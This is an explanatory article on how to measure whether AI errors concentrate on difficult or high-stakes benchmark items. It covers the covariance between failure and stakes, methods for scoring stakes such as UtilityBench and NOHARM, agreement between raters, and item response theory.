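# Measuring whether AI failures cluster on the hardest and highest-stakes cases

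## Why an average error rate can hide the risk

A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks on which developers and outside evaluators test an AI system. Each question, task or patient vignette is an item, or case. The usual result is a single number, the accuracy. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 summary of work at NIST, the US standards agency, describes accuracy as the share of correct outputs across the items. The average error rate is the share of incorrect outputs, so a system with 96.2% accuracy has an error rate of 3.8%.

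In *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe evaluations as the primary evidence for deploying generative AI in high-stakes domains. They compare a benchmark score on its own to an exam average without the answers to the individual questions.

An average error rate doesn't show which items a system failed. If one system makes mistakes on trivia questions and another makes them equally often on drug doses, their error rates match but the harm they do differs. Failures may cluster on hard or high-stakes items, meaning that failure is positively associated with difficulty or stakes. The association may also be negative or absent, so it has to be measured for each system.

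### Failure, difficulty, stakes and severity

A failure is an outcome that counts as wrong under a rule the evaluator set beforehand. An item's difficulty is how likely a stated population of people or AI models is to fail it. The population matters because people and models differ in which items they fail. When NIST analysed 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. People and models may struggle with different questions, or the labels may have been poor even for people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, calls the capabilities of current systems "jagged" because a system may answer expert-level science questions but miscount the objects in a picture. Evaluators often estimate difficulty with item response theory, a family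 of statistical models from educational testing.

The stakes of an item are how much harm a failure on it could do, judged before anyone sees an answer. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a slip in a practice algebra problem, which a student can usually correct with little harm, with a wrong medication dose, which may cause an overdose. Stakes don't always rise with difficulty. Working out a dose may take only simple arithmetic, while a wrong answer to a very hard olympiad problem may have no consequences for anyone.

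Severity is how bad an error actually was, so it is judged from the answer given, while stakes are set by the item itself. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) contrasts a wrong date with a fabricated court ruling. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a test from 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist labelled every answer option according to whether acting on it could plausibly lead to meaningful clinical harm. Two wrong options on the same question can therefore have different labels, although the question has only one level of stakes.

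Severity is closer to the harm that people care about, but only failures have a severity score, so severity alone cannot show whether failures are more common on the important items. To show that, evaluators need a stakes score for every item, including those the system got right.

### What the product of the averages leaves out

Suppose a failure loses the full stakes of an item and a success loses nothing. Let F be 1 if the system fails the item and 0 if it does not, and let S be the item's stakes. The loss on the item is F × S, and the expected loss is the average of that product over all items, written E[FS].

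It is tempting to take a shortcut and multiply the error rate E[F] by the mean stakes E[S]. The covariance, a standard measure of whether two quantities rise and fall together, gives the error in doing so. Its definition is

Cov(F, S) = E[(F − E[F]) × (S − E[S])]

Multiplying out the brackets and averaging each term gives E[FS] − E[F]E[S] − E[F]E[S] + E[F]E[S], which simplifies to E[FS] − E[F]E[S]. Rearranging:

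**expected loss = mean failure rate × mean stakes + covariance of failure and stakes**

Multiplying the average error rate by the average stakes therefore misstates the average loss by exactly the covariance between errors and stakes. The result is too low when failures are more common on high-stakes items and too high when they are less common there.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, 900 are routine, with stakes of 1, and the system fails 2% of them, or 18. The other 100 are critical, with stakes of 50, and the system fails 20% of them, or 20. The average error rate is 38 in 1,000, or 3.8%, and the mean stakes are (900 × 1 + 100 × 50) / 1,000 = 5.9. Multiplying these two averages gives an expected loss of 0.224 per case. But adding up the losses case by case gives 18 × 1 + 20 × 50 = 1,018, or 1.018 per case, about 4.5 times as much. The difference, 0.794, is the covariance between failure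 and stakes.

A second system with the two failure rates reversed fails 20% of the routine cases and 2% of the critical ones. It makes 182 errors, an average error rate of 18.2%, and the product of the averages rises to 1.074. The true expected loss is (180 × 1 + 2 × 50) / 1,000 = 0.28, so the product of the averages overstates it nearly fourfold. The second system makes almost five times as many errors as the first, but its expected loss is only slightly more than a quarter as large.

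The loss would be 0.038 per case if all 38 failures fell on routine cases, and 1.9, fifty times as much, if they all fell on critical cases. An error rate of 3.8% is compatible with any loss in that range.

Weighting each case by its stakes raises the first system's error rate from 3.8% to 17.3% (1.018 / 5.9). This difference of 13.5 percentage points is the severity tilt, which equals the covariance divided by the mean stakes.

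These figures depend heavily on the stakes scale. If critical cases had a stakes value of 5 instead of 50, the first system's true loss would be about 2.2 times the product of the averages, not 4.5 times. The product would still understate the loss, but the estimate of how much is only as reliable as the assigned stakes values.

Insurers face the same problem when they multiply the expected number of claims by the mean claim size. *Severity estimation in dependent collective risk models* (2026) explains that this product gives the expected total when number and size are independent, but otherwise needs a correction based on covariances.

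In *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, Srivastava (2026) writes expected loss as the product of three factors: the probability of failure, the probability that a failure leads to harm, and the expected severity given that both have happened. Conditioning severity on failure matters because, in the worked example, the mean stakes are 5.9 over all cases but 26.8 over the cases that the system failed. The shortcut goes wrong by using 5.9. The second factor also relaxes an assumption made above, since a failure that a reviewer or a permission check catches may do no harm. The formula leaves out harm that occurs without any failure, for instance through misuse, which Srivastava treats separately.

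Measurements on medical image questions suggest that an average error rate can either understate or overstate the risk. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) sorts question types into three tiers of harm and measures how much of the workload a system could answer while keeping its error rate under a limit. On one dataset, with a limit of 20%, weighting the tiers 1, 3 and 9 roughly halved that share compared with equal weights. On another dataset, the share rose slightly. A language model drafted the tiers and the researchers reviewed them, so the amounts deserve some caution.

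### Four claims that are easy to run together

Someone who says that AI errors fall on the worst cases may mean any of these:

1. Failure rises with difficulty.
2. Failure rises with stakes.
3. Errors on hard items are more severe.
4. Actual use contains more hard cases than the benchmark does.

Each claim needs its own evidence. The least surprising claim is that failure rises with difficulty, which is close to true by definition if the evaluator estimates difficulty from the failures of very similar models. This claim still matters for interpreting a score. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports an experiment with five models, each trained on one difficulty level of a set of mathematics problems. Averaging scores over the levels hid differences in how well the models generalised, and scoring each level separately revealed them.

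A system that fails more often on hard cases does not necessarily fail more often on high-stakes ones. In another set of 1,000 cases, half are easy and half are hard, and the system fails on 10% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. As before, 100 cases are critical, with stakes of 50, and 900 are routine, with stakes of 1. If stakes make no difference to failure once difficulty is known, whether the system fails more often on critical cases than on routine ones depends only on how many of the critical cases are hard.

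| Hard cases among the 100 critical ones | Failure rate, critical cases | Failure rate, routine cases | Expected loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 20% | 1.18 |
| 90 | 28% | 19.1% | 1.57 |
| 10 | 12% | 20.9% | 0.79 |

In every row, the average error rate is 20% and hard cases fail three times as often as easy ones. In the top row, difficulty and stakes are unrelated, so the covariance of failure and stakes is zero and multiplying the average error rate by the average stakes gives exactly the right result. In the bottom row, most critical cases are easy, so failure rises with difficulty and falls with stakes.

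The covariance of failure and stakes is the sum of two parts. The first is the covariance, across difficulty levels, between the failure rate and the mean stakes at each level. It produces all the variation in the table. The second is the average covariance of failure and stakes among items of equal difficulty. It could be negative if a developer trained the system to take special care over medical questions, or positive if important cases involved unusual circumstances that the difficulty score misses. So failure can rise with stakes even in a system whose failures are unrelated to measured difficulty.

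The claim about severity concerns how bad failures are when they happen. A system could fail more often on hard items than on easy ones but make only small mistakes on them, or it could fail on them rarely but disastrously. Wang scored the answers of 21 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) to 10,000 queries on a severity scale from 0 to 4. Of the 210 pairs of models, 85 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but differed clearly in how quickly errors became rarer as severity increased. This is good evidence that the error rate doesn't fully capture severity, but it doesn't show that the severe errors occur on the hard items.

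An average error rate depends on the mix of cases as well as on the system. If a system fails 2% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones, its error rate is 4.8% on a benchmark where one item in ten is hard. In a setting where half the cases are hard, the same system's error rate is 16%. The benchmark understates the error rate in that setting because it has a smaller share of hard cases than the deployment mix, meaning the proportions in which different kinds of cases occur in actual use.

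Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated how the items in 25 popular benchmarks are spread over a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. In 10 of the 25, items would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the scale to be evenly spread. They also prove that if the gap between two models changes only gradually with difficulty, a small mismatch between benchmark and use can distort that gap only a little. But an even spread is a neutral reference point that doesn't describe anyone's workload, so the finding doesn't show whether real cases are harder or easier than benchmark items.

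Everyday requests could well be easier than benchmark items. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, points out in its guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), that benchmarks which are too easy or too hard are no use for comparing models. Benchmark builders who want to separate strong models so have a reason to choose items harder than most everyday requests, and the average error rate on those benchmarks may overstate the error rate in everyday use.

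### Decisions to release or rely on a system

A company deciding whether to release a system, or a hospital deciding whether to rely on one, may well set a ceiling on the error rate. Under a 5% ceiling in the 900/100 example, the system that loses 1.018 per case passes and the one that loses 0.28 fails. Choosing between versions by accuracy risks the same mistake. Wind and colleagues averaged results over 34 models and found that replacing a single look-up of reference material with a multi-step search raised accuracy from 76.0% to 78.1%, but also raised high-risk errors from 9.6% to 10.3% of answers. The rise in high-risk errors was small, and both set-ups had fewer of them than the models without references, at 12.0%. But the share of errors that were high-risk grew from 40% to 47%, which a buyer looking only at accuracy would have missed.

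A reversal of this kind is not always evidence of clustering. Lei and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75.0% of answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash only 61.7%, yet Gemini scored higher, 0.823 to 0.730, when each error carried its own penalty. But half of the benchmark consists of questions that a system should decline, and Gemini declined far more of them. It would therefore also lead, by about 77% to 69%, on a simple count of correct answers and proper refusals. The breakdown by subject is more informative because it shows that GPT-5.6 Sol's readiness to answer helped it where penalties were small and exposed it to larger losses where they were large.

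Even a correctly computed expected loss may be the wrong basis for a decision. The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, without saying how to combine them. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, note that the obvious reading, probability times severity summed over all possible events, can class a very unlikely catastrophe as a minimal risk. They argue that the Act instead implies assessing severity first and probability second. An assessor following that order in the 900/100 example would start with the 100 critical cases and find a 20% failure rate, however well the system did on the other 900.

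## Scoring what is at stake in each case

An assessor can start with the critical cases only if someone has identified them. Raters can do this by sorting items into tiers, labeling the possible answers, comparing items with one another, or putting a price on failure.

### Tiers, answer labels, comparisons and prices

Tiers are the simplest option. Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, asked 40 air traffic controllers in China, Singapore and India how serious it would be to miss or misread each kind of information in an instruction to a pilot. They averaged the ratings and rounded them into weights: 1.0 for a callsign, runway or altitude, 0.8 for a heading, and 0.4 for a speed or radio frequency. Tiers are quick to apply, and people who know the work can defend them. But all items in a tier count the same, and ranking the tiers doesn't show how much more serious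 one is than another. Controllers may agree that a runway matters more than a frequency without having any view on how many frequency errors are as bad as one runway error.

Raters can instead label the severity of each possible answer, as in the radiology test by Wind and colleagues. This separates a harmless mistake from a dangerous one on the same question. It requires a list of possible answers, which is easy to get for multiple-choice questions but laborious for free text. An evaluator also needs a rule for turning these labels into a stakes rating for each item, such as using the label of its worst plausible answer.

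Comparisons help because people find it hard to use a rating scale consistently. As *You are an expert annotator* (2024) points out, a rater who has seen more examples may start to read the scale differently. Deciding which of several items is worst doesn't require a scale. But the resulting scores are only relative to the other items in the set, so the item ranked highest may still have low stakes.

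Money has a natural unit and a true zero, so scoring stakes in money doesn't require inventing weights. Some benchmarks made from paid work include the fee for each task. But a fee reflects what the finished work is worth to a client, which may be very different from the harm a failure could do. A mistake in a cheap change to a server's settings might take down a payment system, while a bad draft of an expensive report may only need rewriting. Pricing the harm itself is better in principle, but for injuries and deaths it means choosing a contested value.

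### UtilityBench: stakes from comparisons

UtilityBench, which Lei and colleagues released in October 2026, is an attempt to score stakes by comparison. Half of its 15,000 items are answerable questions from 17 existing datasets in fields such as medicine, law and coding. The other half come from AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that a system should decline to answer, for instance because they leave out necessary information.

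The stakes scores come from Best-Worst Scaling, in which a judge sees several items, usually four, and picks the highest and the lowest on some quality. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) explains that this is efficient because, with four items, two choices settle the order of five of the six pairs. If A is the highest of A, B, C and D, and D is the lowest, then A ranks above the other three, B and C rank above D, and only the order of B and C remains open. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) compares the method with a rating scale for scoring the emotional tone of words and phrases. Scores from two random halves of the judgments correlated at 0.98 for Best-Worst Scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale.

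Language models judged the items in UtilityBench. One model first sorted the items roughly into high, medium and low consequence, which helped decide which items to compare. Lei and colleagues then formed 18,750 groups of four, so that each item appeared in five groups on average. For each group, the judges had to imagine an ordinary adult relying on a definite but wrong answer, and pick the item where this would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. Two models judged each group, a third joined if they disagreed, and two more joined if there was still no majority. There were 1.25 groups per item, somewhat fewer than the 1.5 to 2 that *You are an expert annotator* cites as enough for reliable scores, although having several judges per group should partly make up for this.

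A Bradley-Terry model turns the choices into one score per item, η. It assumes that the probability of a judge placing item i above item j is

P(i above j) = exp(η_i) / (exp(η_i) + exp(η_j))

and the fitting procedure finds the scores that make the observed choices most likely. If two items have equal scores, the probability is one half. If i's score is 1.1 higher, the odds are about 3 to 1. Lei and colleagues convert each score into a cost:

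L_i = 2 × exp(η_i − median η)

The median penalty for an error is 2, so an error on a middling item loses twice what a correct answer earns. This value was chosen because people tend to weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. The penalties range from 0.07 to 104.7, with a mean of 5.12.

The order of these harm scores is better supported than their size. In a Bradley-Terry model, the ratio of two scores is the odds that judges rate one item worse than the other, so it measures how consistently they do so rather than how much worse the harm is. If every judge agreed that losing $110 is worse than losing $100, the fitted ratio could be enormous.

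A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses L. Declining earns 1 if the question calls for it and otherwise loses a refusal price C, set at 2, because the user has to look for help elsewhere. These values imply a rule for when to answer. If a system has probability p of answering an answerable question correctly, it can expect p − (1 − p)L from answering and −C from declining. Answering is at least as good when

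p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L)

UtilityBench sets a penalty of 14.56 for a wrong answer to a question about treating hand tremors. For an answerable question with the same penalty, a system should answer only if its confidence is above 12.56 / 15.56, or about 81%, given the default refusal penalty of 2. Raising the refusal penalty to 8 lowers this threshold to 42%. When the penalty for a wrong answer is 2 or less, the threshold at the default refusal penalty is zero or below, so a system should always guess.

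The overall score, UtilityAUC, also depends on how a system ranks its responses by confidence. Lei and colleagues keep the responses with the highest confidence scores, replace the rest with refusals, and compute the average utility at every possible cut-off. UtilityAUC is the area under the resulting curve, rescaled to run from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). In the main comparison, the only confidence score is whether the model answered or declined.

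The 20 models that they tested scored between 0.635 (GPT-5.4 Mini) and 0.823 (Gemini 3.6 Flash). Some pairs are close on both kinds of accuracy but clearly apart in utility:

| Model | Answerable questions correct | Refusals where required | Wrong answers, share of all items | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 64.6% | 76.9% | 22.6% | 0.719 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 76.4% | 27.1% | 0.668 |
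| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 22.8% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.3% | 78.5% | 24.3% | 0.699 |

The share of wrong answers can be calculated from the published rates, and it explains part of the first gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 often gave a wrong answer where MiMo V2.5 Pro declined, so it made more errors. The two GPT models differ by only 1.5 points in wrong answers, which probably doesn't account for the whole difference in utility. GPT-5.6 Luna's errors may well have been on higher-stakes items.

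When four models could reason at length, their accuracy on answerable questions rose by 7 to 18 points, but they also answered more questions that they should have declined. Their UtilityAUC did not reliably improve, with changes ranging from −0.057 to +0.033. Lei and colleagues also told models to weigh the consequences of an error before answering. In three of four models, this worked less well than a plain hint to decline when unsure, which suggests that models are poor at judging the stakes of a question in isolation.

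### NOHARM: harm labels on clinical actions

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, had physicians label possible actions. The July 2026 version of their benchmark starts from written questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care. The researchers selected 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, and altered them to protect patients' identities. Each case has ten variants that change some details but not the right advice, which brings the total to 1,100 tasks.

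Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Merging duplicates left 4,249 actions. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every action without seeing each other's ratings.

The ratings run from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means a doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is a harm of omission. A rating of 3 or less means a doctor should not take it, so recommending it is a harm of commission. For a simple urinary tract infection, leaving out the standard antibiotic would be a harm of omission, and recommending opioids for the pain would be a harm of commission. Harm is severe at ratings of 1 and 9, moderate at 2 and 8, and mild at 3 and 7. Ratings from 4 to 6 are equivocal and have no harm tier. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, and otherwise drops to a lower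 tier.

Putting appropriateness and harm on one scale saves effort, but it combines two judgments. Physicians may be certain that a piece of advice is right but think that leaving it out would hardly matter, and the scale can't record these judgments separately. The raters also considered only medical harm to the patient, not financial harm.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical references. Across these systems, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so in the other 63%, a system could make a severe error only by recommending something harmful.

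These rates are not forecasts of injuries. The automatic grader often counts an action as omitted when an answer implies it without stating it, and Wu and colleagues caution that the rates depend on their rubric and choice of cases. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*, from January 2026, still gives an older maximum of 22.2% across 31 models, which comes from the first version of the benchmark.

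For an overall score, Wu and colleagues weight mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24, so a severe error counts as much as three moderate ones or 24 mild ones. They tried a grid of possible weights, looked for a region where small changes barely affected the ranking of models, and took the lowest weights at which the rankings from neighbouring settings correlated at 0.95. They didn't base the weights on any measurement of how much worse severe harms are for patients. Steep weights tend to produce stable rankings anyway, because once severe errors dominate the total, raising their weight further changes little.

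### How much the weights matter

Suppose that a test has 600 low-stakes, 300 medium-stakes and 100 high-stakes cases, and that two systems fail as follows:

| System | Failures: low, medium, high | Plain error rate | Weighted 1:2:3 | Weighted 1:8:24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 30, 5 | 12.5% | 11.0% | 8.3% |
| B | 60, 6, 16 | 8.2% | 8.0% | 9.1% |

B looks safer than A with weights of 1:2:3, but A looks safer with weights of 1:8:24. B's severity tilt also moves from −0.2 to +0.9 percentage points, so its failures lean towards high-stakes cases only under the second set of weights. The sign can change because B's failure rate doesn't rise or fall steadily with the stakes. It is 10% in the lowest tier, 2% in the middle and 16% at the top. A's failure rate falls from 15% to 10% to 5%, so its tilt is negative for any weights that increase with the tier. Evaluators who publish the failure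 rate in each tier let readers apply their own weights.

Changing the weights has often had little or no effect on how systems rank. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), which tests how voice assistants handle calls, weights five tiers of harm 10, 5, 4, 2 and 1. Replacing these with 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 left the ranking identical. Chang and colleagues found the same order among eight models when they gave every kind of information equal weight. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, switching between equal weights, 1:2:4 and 1:3:9 hardly affected the ranking of methods, even on the dataset where 1:3:9 halved the workload that a system could take on. Estimates of expected harm therefore depend more on the choice of weights than rankings do.

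Other scoring choices can matter more than the tier weights. In the voice test, counting only unsafe actions, or treating a deferral as half an error, changed the order in the middle of the ranking. UtilityBench's ranking is fairly stable for refusal penalties between 0.5 and 4, but it starts to change noticeably at 8 and substantially from 16. The rule for combining scores also matters. In the air traffic test, one wrong altitude reduces the score for an instruction to 0.68 under a weighted average, but to 0.02 under a weighted geometric mean, which falls close to zero when an important item is missing. The geometric mean correlated better with controllers' ratings of the outputs (0.68, compared with 0.59 for the average).

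A claim that weighting changed a ranking also needs checking. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) measured how fairly eight models treat different groups of people on 12 datasets, with weights of 3, 2 and 1 for severe, moderate and mild harm. They report that GPT-4.1 fell from 60.3 to 47.5 with the weights applied. But their "unweighted" figures are not plain averages of the published scores. GPT-4.1's plain average is 48.6, so the weights lowered its score by only about one point. Switching from plain to weighted averages swaps only two pairs of neighbours in the ranking of all eight models.

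### Topic labels and hindsight

Mekky and colleagues assign stakes by field of use. All their medical, legal, recruitment and mental health datasets are in the top tier, while translation is in the middle one. They acknowledge that medical translation would belong in the top tier. Labeling cases by topic takes almost no effort, but stakes vary widely within a topic. All NOHARM cases are medical, yet doing nothing would risk severe harm in only 37% of them.

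Using topic as a stand-in for stakes also makes a positive result ambiguous. If a system fails more often on medical items than on trivia, it may just be worse at medicine. To show that its failures are more common on high-stakes items, an evaluator would need to find the same pattern within medicine, which is impossible if all medical items have the same score. UtilityBench does better because its stakes scores vary among items from the same source. Lei and colleagues shuffled the models' scores within each source 9,999 times, and no shuffle matched human rankings as well as the original scores did. The models' scores therefore carry some information about individual items, beyond the differences between sources.

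Raters who know how a case turned out are a more serious problem, because they can create an association that isn't there. In the 2023 experiment *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors scored diagnostic decisions from 1 to 10. The written cases had two versions, which differed only in a final sentence about the patient's outcome. The average score was 6.26 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication of a 1988 experiment, supports the same conclusion.

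These raters were judging decisions, but the same could easily happen when people score stakes. Someone who has just read a dangerous answer may give the question a higher score. Items would then look more important because the system failed them. Finishing and locking the stakes scores before running any system prevents this. That rules out using severity scores such as Wang's in their place.

### Agreement between raters

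If two qualified people give the same item very different stakes, the score means little. The simplest check is raw agreement, the share of items on which they match, but this can be misleading. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, doctors reviewing patient records agreed 92.9% of the time on whether there was avoidable harm. Because most records fell into the same category, chance alone would have produced about 92% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

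kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and for the prison reviewers it was only 0.12. Weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement, which suits ordered tiers. Krippendorff's alpha works similarly for any number of raters. Kappa can be too low when one category dominates, so some researchers also report Gwet's AC1, which is less affected.

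For numerical ratings, researchers often report an intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between items. Chang and colleagues report 0.87 for their ratings of the kinds of information in an instruction, but this is the reliability of the average of 40 controllers. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the reliability would be about 0.14 for one controller and 0.33 for an average of three. An evaluator who copied their method with three raters would therefore get much noisier weights.

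Wu and colleagues' headline figure for NOHARM is that 95.5% of ratings on appropriate and inappropriate actions were concordant, meaning that all three physicians were within two points of each other. But ratings of 7, 8 and 9 for the same action would count as concordant, even though they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm, which have weights of 1, 8 and 24. The physicians clearly agreed on what a doctor should do, but the figure is much weaker evidence that they agreed on how bad it would be not to do it.

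Experts disagree about harm. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, 110 nurses rated a mislabelled specimen as moderate harm, and 103 called it a sentinel event, a term for the most serious incidents. A panel whose members agree with each other may still disagree with other raters. In *Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors*, seven experts reached near-complete consensus on 42 of 47 medication errors. Only 25 of their ratings were similar to those of the staff who had originally classified the errors (kappa = 0.34), and the experts' ratings were mostly higher.

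Language models are much cheaper raters, and their raw agreement with experts can be high. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies with a median of 83%. Here too, agreement can be much weaker after correcting for chance. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental health conversations, a model matched experts on whether a reply was harmful 78% to 87% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.33 to 0.39.

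Most of this evidence is about grading answers. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a small test closer to scoring stakes, in which a clinician regraded the importance of 20 clinical facts without seeing the grades that two models had agreed on. Weighted agreement was 0.850, compared with 0.595 expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.63. The clinician lowered the grades of four of the seven facts that the models had graded critical. Twenty facts is a very small sample, but errors in the top tier matter most when that tier has a large weight.

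Models agree with each other mainly where the wording makes the right score obvious. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), three models scored the severity of risks in medical answers. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.71 for statements about dosage but 0.19 for high-alert medication, where scoring takes clinical judgment.

There is also no standard correction for the bias of model judges. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found them more lenient than clinicians, while in *PatientAgentBench* (2026) a model scored clinical safety almost a point lower than clinicians did. Combining several models reduces random noise, but not a bias they share. In the first study, the best single model agreed with the stricter clinician at a kappa of 0.55. Agreement fell to 0.30 when an answer counted as acceptable if at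 least two of four models accepted it.

For UtilityBench, Lei and colleagues compared the models' ranking of 1,500 items by stakes with a ranking by 25 master's and doctoral students, and found a correlation of 0.71. This is decent support for the broad order, but weaker support for the placement of medical and legal items, where a specialist might disagree with both the models and the students.

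How much the raters need to agree depends on the conclusion. Random disagreement weakens the observed association between stakes and failure. In the classical model of measurement error, the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the score's reliability, so with a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.21. Finding no clustering is therefore weak evidence that failures don't cluster if the raters barely agreed. A positive finding is less vulnerable to random noise, but a bias the raters share could still produce it.

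On a widely used scale by Landis and Koch, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. A kappa above 0.6 seems a reasonable minimum for sorting items into tiers, with a higher minimum where a few critical items decide the result. Training can help raters reach it. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, a study of errors in prescribing for children, pharmacists practised on the same records and discussed their differences. They started the real work only after reaching a kappa of at least 0.76 on severity, and a year later they agreed perfectly.

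## Measuring how hard each case is

Stakes scores depend on someone's judgment, but evaluators can often calculate difficulty from existing test results. The simplest measure is the share of test-takers who get a question wrong. If 12 of 40 models get it wrong, its difficulty for those models is 30%. Educational testers usually report the share who get it right and call that the difficulty index, so a larger number on their scale means an easier question.

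In *FinExam-10K*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026) sorted 10,198 preparation questions for two professional finance exams by how many of 17 models answered each one correctly. Ten of the models ran on their providers' servers and seven on local machines, so they calculated the share of correct answers in each group and averaged the two shares with equal weight. They called a question easy if this average was at least two thirds, hard if it was at most one third, and medium if it fell in between. This produced 6,578 easy, 2,183 medium and 1,437 hard questions.

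The main weakness of a failure share is that it depends on which models were tested. Nearly all weak models may fail an item that only half of a group of strong models fail, so shares from two benchmarks aren't comparable if they come from different models. A failure share also doesn't show how well an item separates strong models from weak ones. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that two problems solved by the same fraction of models may not be equally informative. Strong models may solve one and weak models fail it, while success on the other is only weakly related to a model's strength.

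### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) addresses both problems by estimating the difficulty of the items and the ability of the test-takers together. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, give the three-parameter model, in which the probability of a correct answer is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and exp is the exponential function. The other three symbols describe the item:

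- b is its difficulty, on the same scale as ability.
- a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability.
- c is its guessing parameter, the chance of success for a test-taker with very low ability. For a question with four options it might be 0.25.

Setting c to zero gives the two-parameter model. Also fixing a at the same value for every item, usually 1, gives the one-parameter model, also known as the Rasch model. In both models, a test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success.

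For example, a system with an ability of 2 might face three items with difficulties of −1, 2 and 3. If their discrimination is 1.5 and guessing is impossible, the exponent for the first item is −1.5 × (2 − (−1)) = −4.5, so the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−4.5)), or 98.9%. The first row of the table shows the results for all three items, and the other rows change one parameter at a time.

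| Item parameters | Difficulty −1 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.5, c = 0 | 98.9% | 50% | 18.2% |
| a = 0.5, c = 0 | 81.8% | 50% | 37.8% |
| a = 1.5, c = 0.25 | 99.2% | 62.5% | 38.7% |

With lower discrimination, the system fails more of the easy items and fewer of the hard ones. Guessing helps most on the hardest item, where it more than doubles the success rate. An evaluator who ignores guessing on a multiple-choice test will therefore underestimate how hard the hardest items are. But a guessing parameter makes little sense for a coding task, where random actions almost never succeed.

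The model also separates an item's difficulty from the ability of the group that took it. If an item has a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 1.5, 95% of test-takers with an ability of 0 fail it, as do 50% of those with an ability of 2 and 5% of those with an ability of 4. The item's difficulty is 2 for all three groups, even though their failure rates differ.

If every model answers every item, a one-parameter IRT model ranks the items exactly as the failure share does and changes only the spacing between their difficulty scores. IRT is more useful when models answered different sets of items, or when items differ in discrimination or in how easy they are to guess. A negative discrimination estimate means weaker models do better on the item than stronger ones, which often indicates a wrong answer key.

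These models assume that a single ability explains performance on all the items, and that among AI models of equal ability, success on one item doesn't predict success on another. The first assumption can be nearly true even of a broad test. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) studied a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They estimated one ability for science and mathematics subjects and another for all other subjects, and the two correlated at 0.965. The second assumption fails when several questions share a passage or a patient history, because an AI model that misreads the shared text may get them all wrong.

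### Fitting the models

An evaluator starts with only a table of right and wrong answers, and has to estimate the abilities and the item parameters from it. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo describe a classic procedure, Birnbaum's method:

1. Give each model a starting ability, such as its number of correct answers.
2. Treat these abilities as true and find the item parameters that make the observed answers most likely.
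3. Treat those item parameters as true and find the most likely abilities.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions, so evaluators fix the scale by convention, for example by giving the models a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A difficulty of 2 estimated using one set of models is therefore not the same as a difficulty of 2 estimated using a stronger set.

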